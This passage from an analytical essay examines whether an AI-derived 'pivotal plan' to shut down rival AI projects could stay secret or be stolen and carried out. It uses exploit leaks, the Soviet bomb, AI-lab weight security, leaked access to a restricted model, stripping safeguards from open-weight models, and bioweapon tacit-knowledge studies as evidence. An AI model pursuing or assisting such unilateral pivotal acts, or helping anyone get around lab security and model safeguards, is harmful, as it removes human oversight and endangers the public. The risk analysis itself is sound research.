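Criminal use of iPhone exploits has grown since then. In November, *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reported that about 75% of the infections iVerify detected came from criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, a newer set of iPhone exploits. The company found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by ordinary consumers. iVerify sells protection against these infections, and people who suspect something is wrong are presumably more likely to scan their phones, so the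 rate for all iPhones could be lower.

Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, followed one operation that spreads Coruna, DarkSword and two related exploit sets through online adverts. Between May and November 2026, they linked it to more than 480 advertising domains aimed at people in over 47 countries. The operators distribute exploits that others wrote, and their accounting system credits each stolen wallet to the sales channel that brought in the victim. At the end of November, WhatsApp announced that it would require iPhone users with vulnerable software to update it. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS as Website-Based Malware Attacks* (2026) suggests that sets like Coruna and DarkSword are the likely reason, although WhatsApp did not name them.

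All this happened after the fixes came out. Coruna does not work on current iPhone software, and Apple fixed one of the most important flaws it exploits in January 2024, more than a year before Google's researchers first saw it in use. As with EternalBlue, publishing a fix was much quicker than getting everybody to install it. Even people who install the fixes may still be at risk. Google's researchers warn that several groups now have Coruna's techniques and can combine them with newly found flaws. The code Roshan and Stein recovered also included a set that reuses part of DarkSword to target phones that already have the fixes against it.

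### The bomb design from Los Alamos

The closest historical parallel to a stolen pivotal plan is the design of the plutonium bomb, because some Americans wanted to use their monopoly on the bomb to stop anyone else from getting one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued in early 1946 that the United States should not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and that if one tried, the United States should destroy its means of making them before it got far. Groves's proposal, applied to AI instead of atomic weapons, is more or less a pivotal act.

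By then the bomb's design had already leaked to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where American and British scientists had developed it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, arrived there with the British team in August 1944. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test explosion, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he first contacted the Soviets, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, separately passed on what they knew. Soviet scientists could therefore compare their accounts, which mattered because Soviet leaders feared being fooled by planted information.

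The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after Fuchs handed over the description. In July 1949, the CIA had put the most probable date at mid-1953.

A committee of the US Congress said in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway, in his history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the saving at one to two years. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, later wrote that his team had a lighter and more powerful design of its own, which it tested in 1951, but that the first bomb copied the American one because everyone knew it worked. The two-year gap between the tests fits Holloway's range, but it is only a rough guide to the time saved. Without the copy, the team could have put all its effort into its own design from the start, but it would have lacked the experience of building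 the first bomb.

Some historians think even these estimates are too high. The slowest part of the Soviet project was finding uranium and producing plutonium, which a description of the finished bomb did not speed up much.

The damage is hard to measure. Nobody has used a Soviet nuclear weapon in war. About five months after the first Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, and historians still argue over whether having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Much of this would probably have happened a year or two later anyway. Hall thought he had done some good, and explained in the 1990s that he had feared what an American monopoly might lead to.

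Hall gave away details of the bomb's design because the bomb could give one country dominance. A pivotal plan to shut down every rival AI project would promise its owners similar dominance, so some of the people working on it might well come to share his motive for leaking it.

The leak did not by itself defeat Groves's idea, however. The United States had a monopoly for four years and never used it to destroy the Soviet programme. The owners of a pivotal plan might need only a few weeks to carry it out, and a thief who took four years to build a copy would then be too late to interfere.

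### Retargeting or only copying?

The five cases give uneven support to the argument that thieves can retarget a stolen capability.

| Case | Time until outsiders used it | What they did with it | Retargeted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | 28 days from publication to WannaCry | Extortion and sabotage, mostly indiscriminate | Yes |
| Stuxnet | Weeks from discovery | Ordinary computer crime | Only the way in |
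| Trenchant | Unknown | Unknown | No public evidence |
| Coruna | Three known users within a year | Spying on selected people, then mass theft | Yes, though its maker is uncertain |
| Plutonium bomb | Just over four years from Fuchs's description to the test | Built the same weapon for the other side | No |

EternalBlue is the strongest evidence because its origin, its release and both of the big attacks that used it are well established. It was also very general, since access to a computer is useful to spies, blackmailers and saboteurs alike. The NSA's restraint lay in how its staff chose to use the exploit, so the exploit had no built-in safeguards for a thief to remove. Coruna was general in the same way. With Stuxnet, people reused the general part and apparently left the specialised part alone. If a pivotal plan had the same structure, the parts most likely to cause trouble would be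 the ones that got its owners into position to carry out the final step, and a thief might have no interest in that step.

The bomb may be the more worrying precedent for some plans, even though it involved no retargeting. Soviet scientists wanted the weapon for the same purpose as its makers, and the monopoly ended once they had it. If a plan required its owners to be the only ones with a capability, perhaps for years while they enforced a ban on dangerous AI, it would fail in the same way once one capable state copied that capability.

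All of the measured damage was far smaller than what people fear from a pivotal plan. NotPetya did $10 billion of damage, roughly 0.01% of world economic output in 2017, while Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is a fall in output of more than half. These cases are better evidence that thieves will find new uses for a capability than that the results will be catastrophic. How bad the results are depends on how destructive the capability is, and a pivotal plan would have to be far more powerful than EternalBlue.

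### Leaks and secrets that nobody recorded

A search for leaks will mostly find the ones that ended badly, because a stolen exploit that nobody uses leaves no victims and may never lead to a prosecution. The Shadow Brokers' release gives a hint of the proportions. Microsoft listed twelve Windows exploits in the batch that contained EternalBlue, and only a few of them played a known part in a mass attack.

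Secrets that never leaked are even harder to count. The US government disclosed 39 zero-days in 2023, according to a headline from Zero Day, but it does not publish how many it kept for its own use. Without that number, outsiders cannot work out what share of such secrets leak. The five cases are therefore not enough to estimate the chance that other people obtain the plan, which is the first figure in the chain of probabilities.

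The record leaves out leaks that nobody has detected, although leaks may still be rarer and less harmful than the famous ones suggest. Somebody uploaded an early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, and for years nobody recognised it. John Cairncross, who worked at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Bletchley Park is often cited as proof that a large group can keep a secret, because thousands of people worked there during the war and the public didn't learn of its main achievement until 1974. Historians identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, an engineer called Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, more than seventy years after he worked there.

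## How long could a plan be kept from others?

The chance that other people obtain a pivotal plan grows with time, but the owners may need secrecy only until they have carried it out. They therefore care about the plan's secrecy lifetime, the time until someone outside the intended group has it. That lifetime ends as soon as a holder leaks the plan, an intruder steals it, or a rival discovers it independently, most likely by asking its own AI system.

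### A simple model

Suppose that n people hold the plan and m rival AI systems could produce it. Each holder has the same leak rate, which covers both giving the plan away and losing it to a thief. Each rival system has the same discovery rate. If the rates never change and none of these events affects any other, the probability that the plan is still secret after t years is

S(t) = exp(−(n × leak rate + m × discovery rate) × t)

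The rates add up because a single leak, theft or discovery is enough.

In an invented example, a plan has 50 holders, each with a leak rate of 1% a year, and three rival systems, each with a discovery rate of 30% a year. Leaks contribute 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 and discoveries contribute 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, for a combined rate of 1.4 a year. The half-life, after which the plan has an even chance of still being secret, is ln 2 / 1.4, or about six months. The probability that the plan stays secret is 70% for three months and 6% for two years. Yudkowsky guessed that the first developers of AGI would have between three months and two years to act. Developers in this example would have a fair chance of keeping the plan secret long enough if they could finish in three months, but a poor chance if they needed two years.

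Changing the numbers of holders and rivals gives very different results.

| Holders and rivals | Half-life | Still secret after 3 months | Still secret after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 holders, 3 rivals | 6 months | 70% | 6% |
| 10 holders, 3 rivals | 8 months | 78% | 14% |
| 50 holders, no rivals | 17 months | 88% | 37% |
| 2,000 holders, 3 rivals | 12 days | Less than 1% | Practically 0% |

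With 50 holders, discovery by rivals is a bigger problem than leaks. Even if no holder leaked, the half-life would rise only to about nine months, because the three rivals would still be looking. With thousands of holders, leaks matter far more than discovery.

### How the assumptions fail

The holders are not independent. They probably work in the same few buildings and store the plan on the same network, so one break-in could expose it however many holders there are. The rivals are not independent either, since they train their systems on much the same text, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Several might find the plan at about the same time, or none might. If each holder and each rival keeps the same individual risk, this clustering makes the plan more likely to stay secret than the formula implies.

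Not knowing the rates has a similar effect. Suppose the owners think the total rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2.6 a year, which still averages 1.4. The chance of keeping the plan from others for three months hardly changes, at 74%, but the chance of keeping it from them for two years rises from 6% to 34%. Nearly all of that 34% comes from the case where the rate is 0.2.

Other failures make the formula too optimistic. Leaks and discoveries can each make the other more likely. If a holder leaks only the general idea, every rival who hears it has a better chance of finding the rest. The discovery rate also rises as rivals improve. A laboratory a year behind might have almost no chance of producing the plan today but a very good chance in a year, so a constant rate overstates the early danger and understates the later danger.

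The formula also says nothing about whether the owners would notice. Trenchant needed thirty months to find out that someone was selling its exploits.

### Security at the leading AI companies

Anyone who stole the oracle could ask it for the plan. The plan is therefore no safer than the oracle's weights, the learned numbers that determine what an AI model can do.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the kind that the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities.

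A plan to shut down every other country's AI projects would surely become one of those top priorities as soon as a foreign intelligence service heard of it. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 "currently not possible", and some of its experts doubted that any system could ever seriously hinder such an operation. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, released in 2026, is an attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements.

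The leading companies are apparently some way below that. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just under it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. But Anthropic's own risk report from August said that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, were outside the scope of its current safeguards, and that no leading developer could stop them.

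Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said that better security would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Mehta points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could also slow the development of new models. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that the companies have started to respond in other ways, such as recruiting from American intelligence agencies.

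Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI have already used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reach private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They were testing security, so the break-in shows that a weakness existed but not that a hostile group found it.

Claude Mythos Preview is closer to what an oracle's owners would have to worry about. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding software flaws, and in April 2026 gave about 40 companies access to help them strengthen their defences. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few people in a private online chat started using the model on the day Anthropic announced this. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Hackers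 had earlier taken details of Anthropic's past practices from another company, Mercor, and the group used these to guess where the model was. They reportedly didn't use it for attacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, so there is no sign that the weights leaked. But keeping an oracle's weights secure might not keep its plan secret, because an intruder who could question it for a few weeks might get the plan without taking the weights.

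David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said that China must have got in already, but he was guessing from how easily the chat group had done it. His point about numbers agrees with the model. At a leak rate of 1% per holder per year, 2,000 holders would produce an average of 20 leaks a year.

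### Why a plan is harder to guard than weights

RAND expected the weights of leading models to take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice and slow down. One of its proposed measures is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. RAND's experts disagreed about how well such limits would protect weights, but they would do very little to protect a plan. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a terabyte of weights, but only ten seconds to copy a ten-megabyte plan.

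Software can also run a model without anyone reading its weights, so RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights but make copying them difficult. But people have to read a plan to follow it. Dividing the plan among teams would reduce what each person sees, but someone would still have to read each part.

The know-how for building AI is a closer analogy to a plan than model weights are. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, held a workshop with 20 experts on how to protect the techniques that improve AI systems. The participants said that some of the most valuable techniques are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. One example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models. They also thought that even fairly unskilled attackers could exploit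 careless or disloyal people.

Complexity gives some protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider large, intricate innovations harder to steal than small ones, and nobody is likely to memorise the DNA sequences for a self-replicating machine. But an employee could easily remember what kind of machine it was and roughly how it worked. A rival might then ask a capable AI to fill in the details, which would be much easier than finding the idea.

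The strictest protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe includes on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work. The owners of a pivotal plan might be able to persuade 50 people to live like that for three months, but two years would be much harder.

The questions put to the oracle also reveal part of the plan. With an oracle like the Scientist AI, a log of the queries to the Predictor would contain both failed and successful designs, and the probabilities would show which were which. A thief who got only the questions could still learn what the owners were trying to do and which approaches they took seriously. The owners might want to keep the log so they could check the oracle's work, but they would need to guard it as carefully as the finished plan.

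### Bigger leads may leak faster

A pivotal plan would put its owners far ahead of everyone else, at least in the capability it described. Bostrom suggests that a large technological lead might be harder to keep secret than a small one. He writes that perhaps weapons come in generations and a country cannot hide much more than one generation beyond what its enemy already has. If so, a country that invents new generations faster does not increase its lead, because its enemy advances too, possibly to a level at which wars become more destructive.

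Bostrom offers this as a possibility and gives no data for it, but there are obvious reasons it might be true. A bigger prize justifies more spying, and a government that is hopelessly behind has more to gain from theft than from its own research. The Soviet Union, for example, had Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb before anybody had tested one.

Suppose that, in the invented example, foreign governments learn of the plan and make it their top priority, which raises each holder's leak rate from 1% to 3% a year. The half-life falls from six months to three and a half months. The plan's chance of staying secret falls to 55% for three months and to less than 1% for two years.

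A very large lead could also protect the owners, if thieves were too far behind to understand what they had stolen. Bostrom's suggestion is about how fast information gets out, but a leak to such thieves would do little harm even though it ended the secrecy.

His argument is most worrying for owners who hope to stay ahead by inventing one thing after another. They might ask the oracle for a new plan each time the old one leaked, and hand their enemies a series of weapons that nobody would otherwise have built. Owners who need a single plan, and only for a few weeks, have less reason to worry.

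### Finding the same thing independently

The best data on independent discovery come from zero-days. These are only an analogy, because a zero-day is a flaw in an existing product that many people may be examining, while a pivotal plan might require a completely new invention.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, RAND, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) used records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as the Chromium browser and Android, and estimated that someone else independently finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year of their first discovery.

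Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws each team studied. The private collection belonged to people who were good at finding obscure flaws and kept quiet about them. The other records cover flaws that people reported to the software's makers, often for a reward, in products that many others were also searching. Neither team could count people who rediscovered a flaw and told nobody, so both estimates may be too low.

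In the model, if there were no leaks, a 5.7% chance of discovery each year would give a half-life of nearly 12 years, and a 20% chance would give about three years. The invented example assumes much faster discovery, with a half-life of nine months counting only discovery by the three rivals.

The 2017 estimates describe human searchers, so AI could plausibly make up the difference. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in April 2026 that Mozilla had used the same model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A flaw that people have overlooked for decades may not stay hidden for long once several companies have models that can find it.

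Two events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that rival AI companies can make the same discovery at nearly the same time. Both were in theoretical computer science, so they are also analogies for a pivotal plan.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Researchers had relied on it for about 25 years to argue that other problems were hard. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was before OpenAI's release, so the algorithm could not have come from it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

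Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day, 23 November. The problem is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns which formulas a computer can evaluate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. It had been open since the late 1970s.

The discoveries may have been further apart in time than their releases, because a company with an unpublished proof has a strong reason to publish when it hears that a competitor is about to. Matching discoveries also attract more attention than unmatched ones, and two of them are too few to calculate a rate. Both companies also knew exactly which problems they wanted to solve and had software that could check the answers, whereas nobody can check a pivotal plan as conclusively.

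Rivals could probably discover a pivotal plan independently. Any company that fears its rivals could think to ask its oracle how to stop them, and if one company's oracle could answer, another's might soon be able to. If rivals made the discovery at a constant rate, taking one month on average, the secret's half-life would be about three weeks even if nobody leaked it. Limiting how many people know the plan would then do little to keep it secret for longer.

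### Telling a leak from a rediscovery

When a rival produces the same result, the owners may not be able to tell how the rival got it. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows why. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

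The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been doing related work that they had not yet published. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool over the previous two months, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. The dispute, which *Live Science* covered that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, remains unresolved.

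The two accounts are partly compatible. A team that heard respected researchers were making progress with some approach could save a lot of time by trying it first, even without seeing any of their work. Bostrom would call that an idea hazard. The two sides dispute whether anything like this happened here, and the proof can't resolve the dispute because a method looks much the same whether someone borrowed it or rediscovered it.

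The owners of a pivotal plan would probably know less than Buckmaster, since a rival that had the plan would not publish it. They might see only a few signs, such as a competitor suddenly buying unusual equipment. If a spy on their staff had leaked the plan, they would need to find that person before telling the staff anything more. If the rival had discovered the plan independently, hunting for a spy would waste time and might drive away loyal people. Trenchant did have a thief, but someone else lost his job over the leak.

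Buckmaster's prompts are a warning too, even if OpenAI is right that they had no influence. Owners who used another company's AI for any part of the work would send that company a record of what they were working on. They could avoid this by using only their own systems, if those were good enough.

### How soon anyone could try

So far the rivals have been a few companies with the best models, but there would be many more if people could download a model capable of producing the plan. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models, remove their safeguards and ask them anything without the developer knowing.

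The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The cybersecurity estimate is more relevant if the plan is an exploit.

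An unreleased oracle could be well ahead of any public model, so the lag behind it would be longer. Test scores are also an imperfect guide to when a model could invent something new. But if the lag for pivotal plans were close to six months, the danger would be fairly low while a few companies had the capability, then rise sharply when somebody published good enough weights, rather than building up steadily as the formula assumes. Owners who expected this would have a deadline, and might be tempted to act before they had finished checking the plan.

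### Showing that it can be done

In December 2026 the US government revealed that AI companies had made discoveries they were not publishing. The National Security Agency and two other US agencies said that several companies had disclosed findings affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies said the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat, but did not say what the companies had found or which systems it affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

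Before the official warning, there were days of rumours that an AI had found a way to crack widely used encryption (Tangermann, 2026, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*). No company has announced finding one, and the rumours may be wrong about the details. But the warning gave anyone with a capable model a good reason to start looking for one. The government presumably accepted that risk because organisations had to know that they should replace their encryption.

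Carrying out a pivotal plan would reveal much more than a warning does. It would prove that the act was possible, and it might leave evidence for others to study, such as the remains of machines or, as with Stuxnet, code on the computers it attacked. Anyone who wanted the capability for something else could start from that evidence.

The details would therefore still need guarding after the act had succeeded, probably for much longer than the act itself took. Success would at least reduce the number of rivals. If the act shut down every other advanced AI project, there might be no AI systems left that could rediscover the plan, and the remaining danger would come from human researchers and leaks.

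Leaks alone would be enough to worry about, even with no rivals. If 50 people held the plan and each had a 1% chance of leaking it each year, it would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret for ten years. With ten holders, the chance would be 37%. To raise it to 90%, each of the ten would need a leak rate of about 0.1% a year, far lower than anyone could promise for a secret that intelligence agencies around the world knew existed.

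A government that copied the encrypted plan before the act might be able to read it years later without breaking in again, whatever the owners had done with their own copies. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The owners could destroy their copies after the act, unless they needed the capability again to stop somebody from rebuilding. Even if they destroyed their copies, the people who had worked on the plan would remember the main idea.

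## Could someone who stole the plan carry it out?

Someone who steals a pivotal plan still has to carry it out. The probability that they can is the second figure in the chain of probabilities. It may be close to 1 for finished code and very low for the design of a new machine. Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The evidence comes from weapons programmes and experiments with beginners, so it applies to a pivotal plan only by analogy.

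### Instructions that were not enough

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied the spread of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections of their work. They concluded that making the weapons depends crucially on skill embodied in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and anyone who wanted one later would partly have to reinvent it.

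An article in The Independent describes how badly the first atomic bomb designers misjudged their task. The physicists expected the difficulty to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

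But those people were inventing the bomb, whereas a thief would be copying a finished design. Britain is a closer comparison, because some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and brought their skills home. The British government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952. Britain spent much of that time producing plutonium, so the delay is weak evidence that it lacked skill.

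A Soviet anthrax weapon is a better test, because the people trying to copy it already had samples of the bacteria. The biodefence researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute sent its design to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff received extensive written procedures but took five years to produce the weapon. They could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the procedures to the plant's equipment, staff and local conditions then took three more years, and the result differed from the original.

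Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no single person has all the tacit knowledge a project needs. Individuals hold some of it, and may not realise that one of their habits matters. Some exists only in a team that has worked together, and is lost when the team splits up. On this view, a thief who got the plan and hired one of the owners' engineers would still lack much of this knowledge. Most thieves would also have to hide what they were doing, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found that hiding a programme restricts how knowledge spreads inside it.

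The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological weapons failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological programme the most extensive found outside a government. Nobody is known to have died from it. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Fox News.

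Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the main study of the cult, drew on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study, explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, how much a thief could do with a pivotal plan depends heavily on which kind of work the plan requires.

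Tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the cult's failures, though. The anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. No amount of skill would have made that attack work, and a correct plan would have warned against it. Danzig and colleagues also thought persistence was key to the cult's success with sarin. A thief with several years to work could make many mistakes and still carry out the plan.

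### Designs that nobody can get right first time

In Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI works out a set of DNA sequences, a laboratory turns them into molecules, and the molecules assemble into tiny machines. Online critics object that no intelligence could get such a design right without repeated experiments, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists needed particle accelerators to learn how matter behaves at high energies, and engineers needed a lot of trial and error to make a reliable transistor. Similarly, a designer of new molecular machines would have to make the molecules and measure them. AI can now predict the shapes of many proteins, but knowing a protein's shape is not enough to fully predict what it will do.

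Defenders of the scenarios reply that the AI needs only one design that works. It could avoid parts whose behaviour is hard to predict, much as a plumber can deliver water reliably without predicting every swirl in the pipe. It could also include the experiments in the plan and say what to do after each result. The dispute is about how far reasoning can replace measurement, and neither side has much direct evidence because nobody has built such machines.

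If the critics are right, the oracle's first answer would be more like a research programme than a blueprint. A thief who stole it immediately would get a list of promising experiments. Someone who stole the file a year later would also get the owners' results, including which approaches had failed. The file would become more dangerous as the owners added their results, so it would need the best protection towards the end, when more people would probably have seen it.

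### A bomb design from public sources

The usual reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is the Nth Country Experiment. From May 1964 to April 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), two recent PhDs began the work and a third joined later.

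After about three person-years of work, they had a credible design for a plutonium implosion weapon, the more difficult of the two types that the United States had built during the war. The National Security Archive (2003) reports that the device would have been as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb "if constructed and tested". In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) writes that the government's summary of the experiment drew wide attention when it was released to the public, because an official study had said that there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons.

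The experiment is good evidence that outsiders can master the design of a weapon without an experienced teacher. But nobody built the bomb, so the physicists did not have to obtain plutonium, shape it, or make the other parts to the required precision. They also had help that a real newcomer would lack, since Livermore gave them computer support and its staff sent back results for the tests they described.

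A thief with a pivotal plan would start roughly where these physicists finished, with a design on paper. The experiment therefore measured the part of the job that the thief could skip. It is still relevant to theft because a thief needs people who can understand the design, and the three physicists show that such people can come from outside an existing weapons programme.

### The owners need to be told too

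The strongest argument that a thief could use a stolen plan is that its owners would also lack the tacit knowledge it requires, since they have never carried out a pivotal act. The plan therefore has to spell out whatever they do not know or rely on methods that need no special skill, and the better it does this, the more it helps a thief.

This is only an argument, and it assumes that the thief resembles the owners. A plan could rely on staff and equipment that only the owners have. Stepnogorsk shows how much trouble a change of site can cause, even inside one country's weapons programme. Owners could therefore ask the oracle for instructions that only their own laboratory could easily follow, but the plan would then be harder to move if they lost the building or key staff.

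An oracle could put some skills into words more fully than others. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for abilities that take anything from days to years to learn, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. The first two columns below give their estimates for laboratory biology. The last column is a guess about what a good written plan could add.

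| Skill | Time to learn | What a plan could add |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Little, but practice is enough |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | A lot |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | A lot, because people have documented the fixes |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Some, if the oracle knew the conditions |
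| Diagnosing failures that nobody has described | Years | Little, unless the oracle foresaw them |

AI may also be able to write down knowledge that experts cannot put into words themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can learn from experts' decisions and express the underlying knowledge in words that help novices. This would work only for skills that somebody already has. If a pivotal plan used a completely new technology, the oracle would have no experts to learn from.

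Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI instructions remove the barrier. She argues that people without enough relevant knowledge cannot tell whether the guidance is right, and that even perfect guidance does not give them manual skill or the expertise to adjust to local conditions. An honest and very accurate oracle would make fewer errors, which would weaken her point about spotting them but not her point about skill.

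Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that amateurs don't always fail. But it fits Danzig's remark about chemistry, so it is weaker evidence about biology or new kinds of machine.

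### What happened when novices had AI help

Two 2026 studies tested how much AI helps people with little experience of biology. The study that used computer tasks found a large benefit, but the one that put people in a laboratory found a small benefit at most.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading AI models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, and each person worked under only one of the conditions. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for some of them.

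Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. The AI models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting the models' best results. The study's weaknesses include the small group that answered the written questions and a few participants finding some of the test questions online, but a fourfold difference is probably too large for these to explain.

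The research group Active Site ran the laboratory trial. By then, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts, and the trial tested whether novices could use such a model's knowledge in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The only training they received was in safety.

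Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but even this could have been chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

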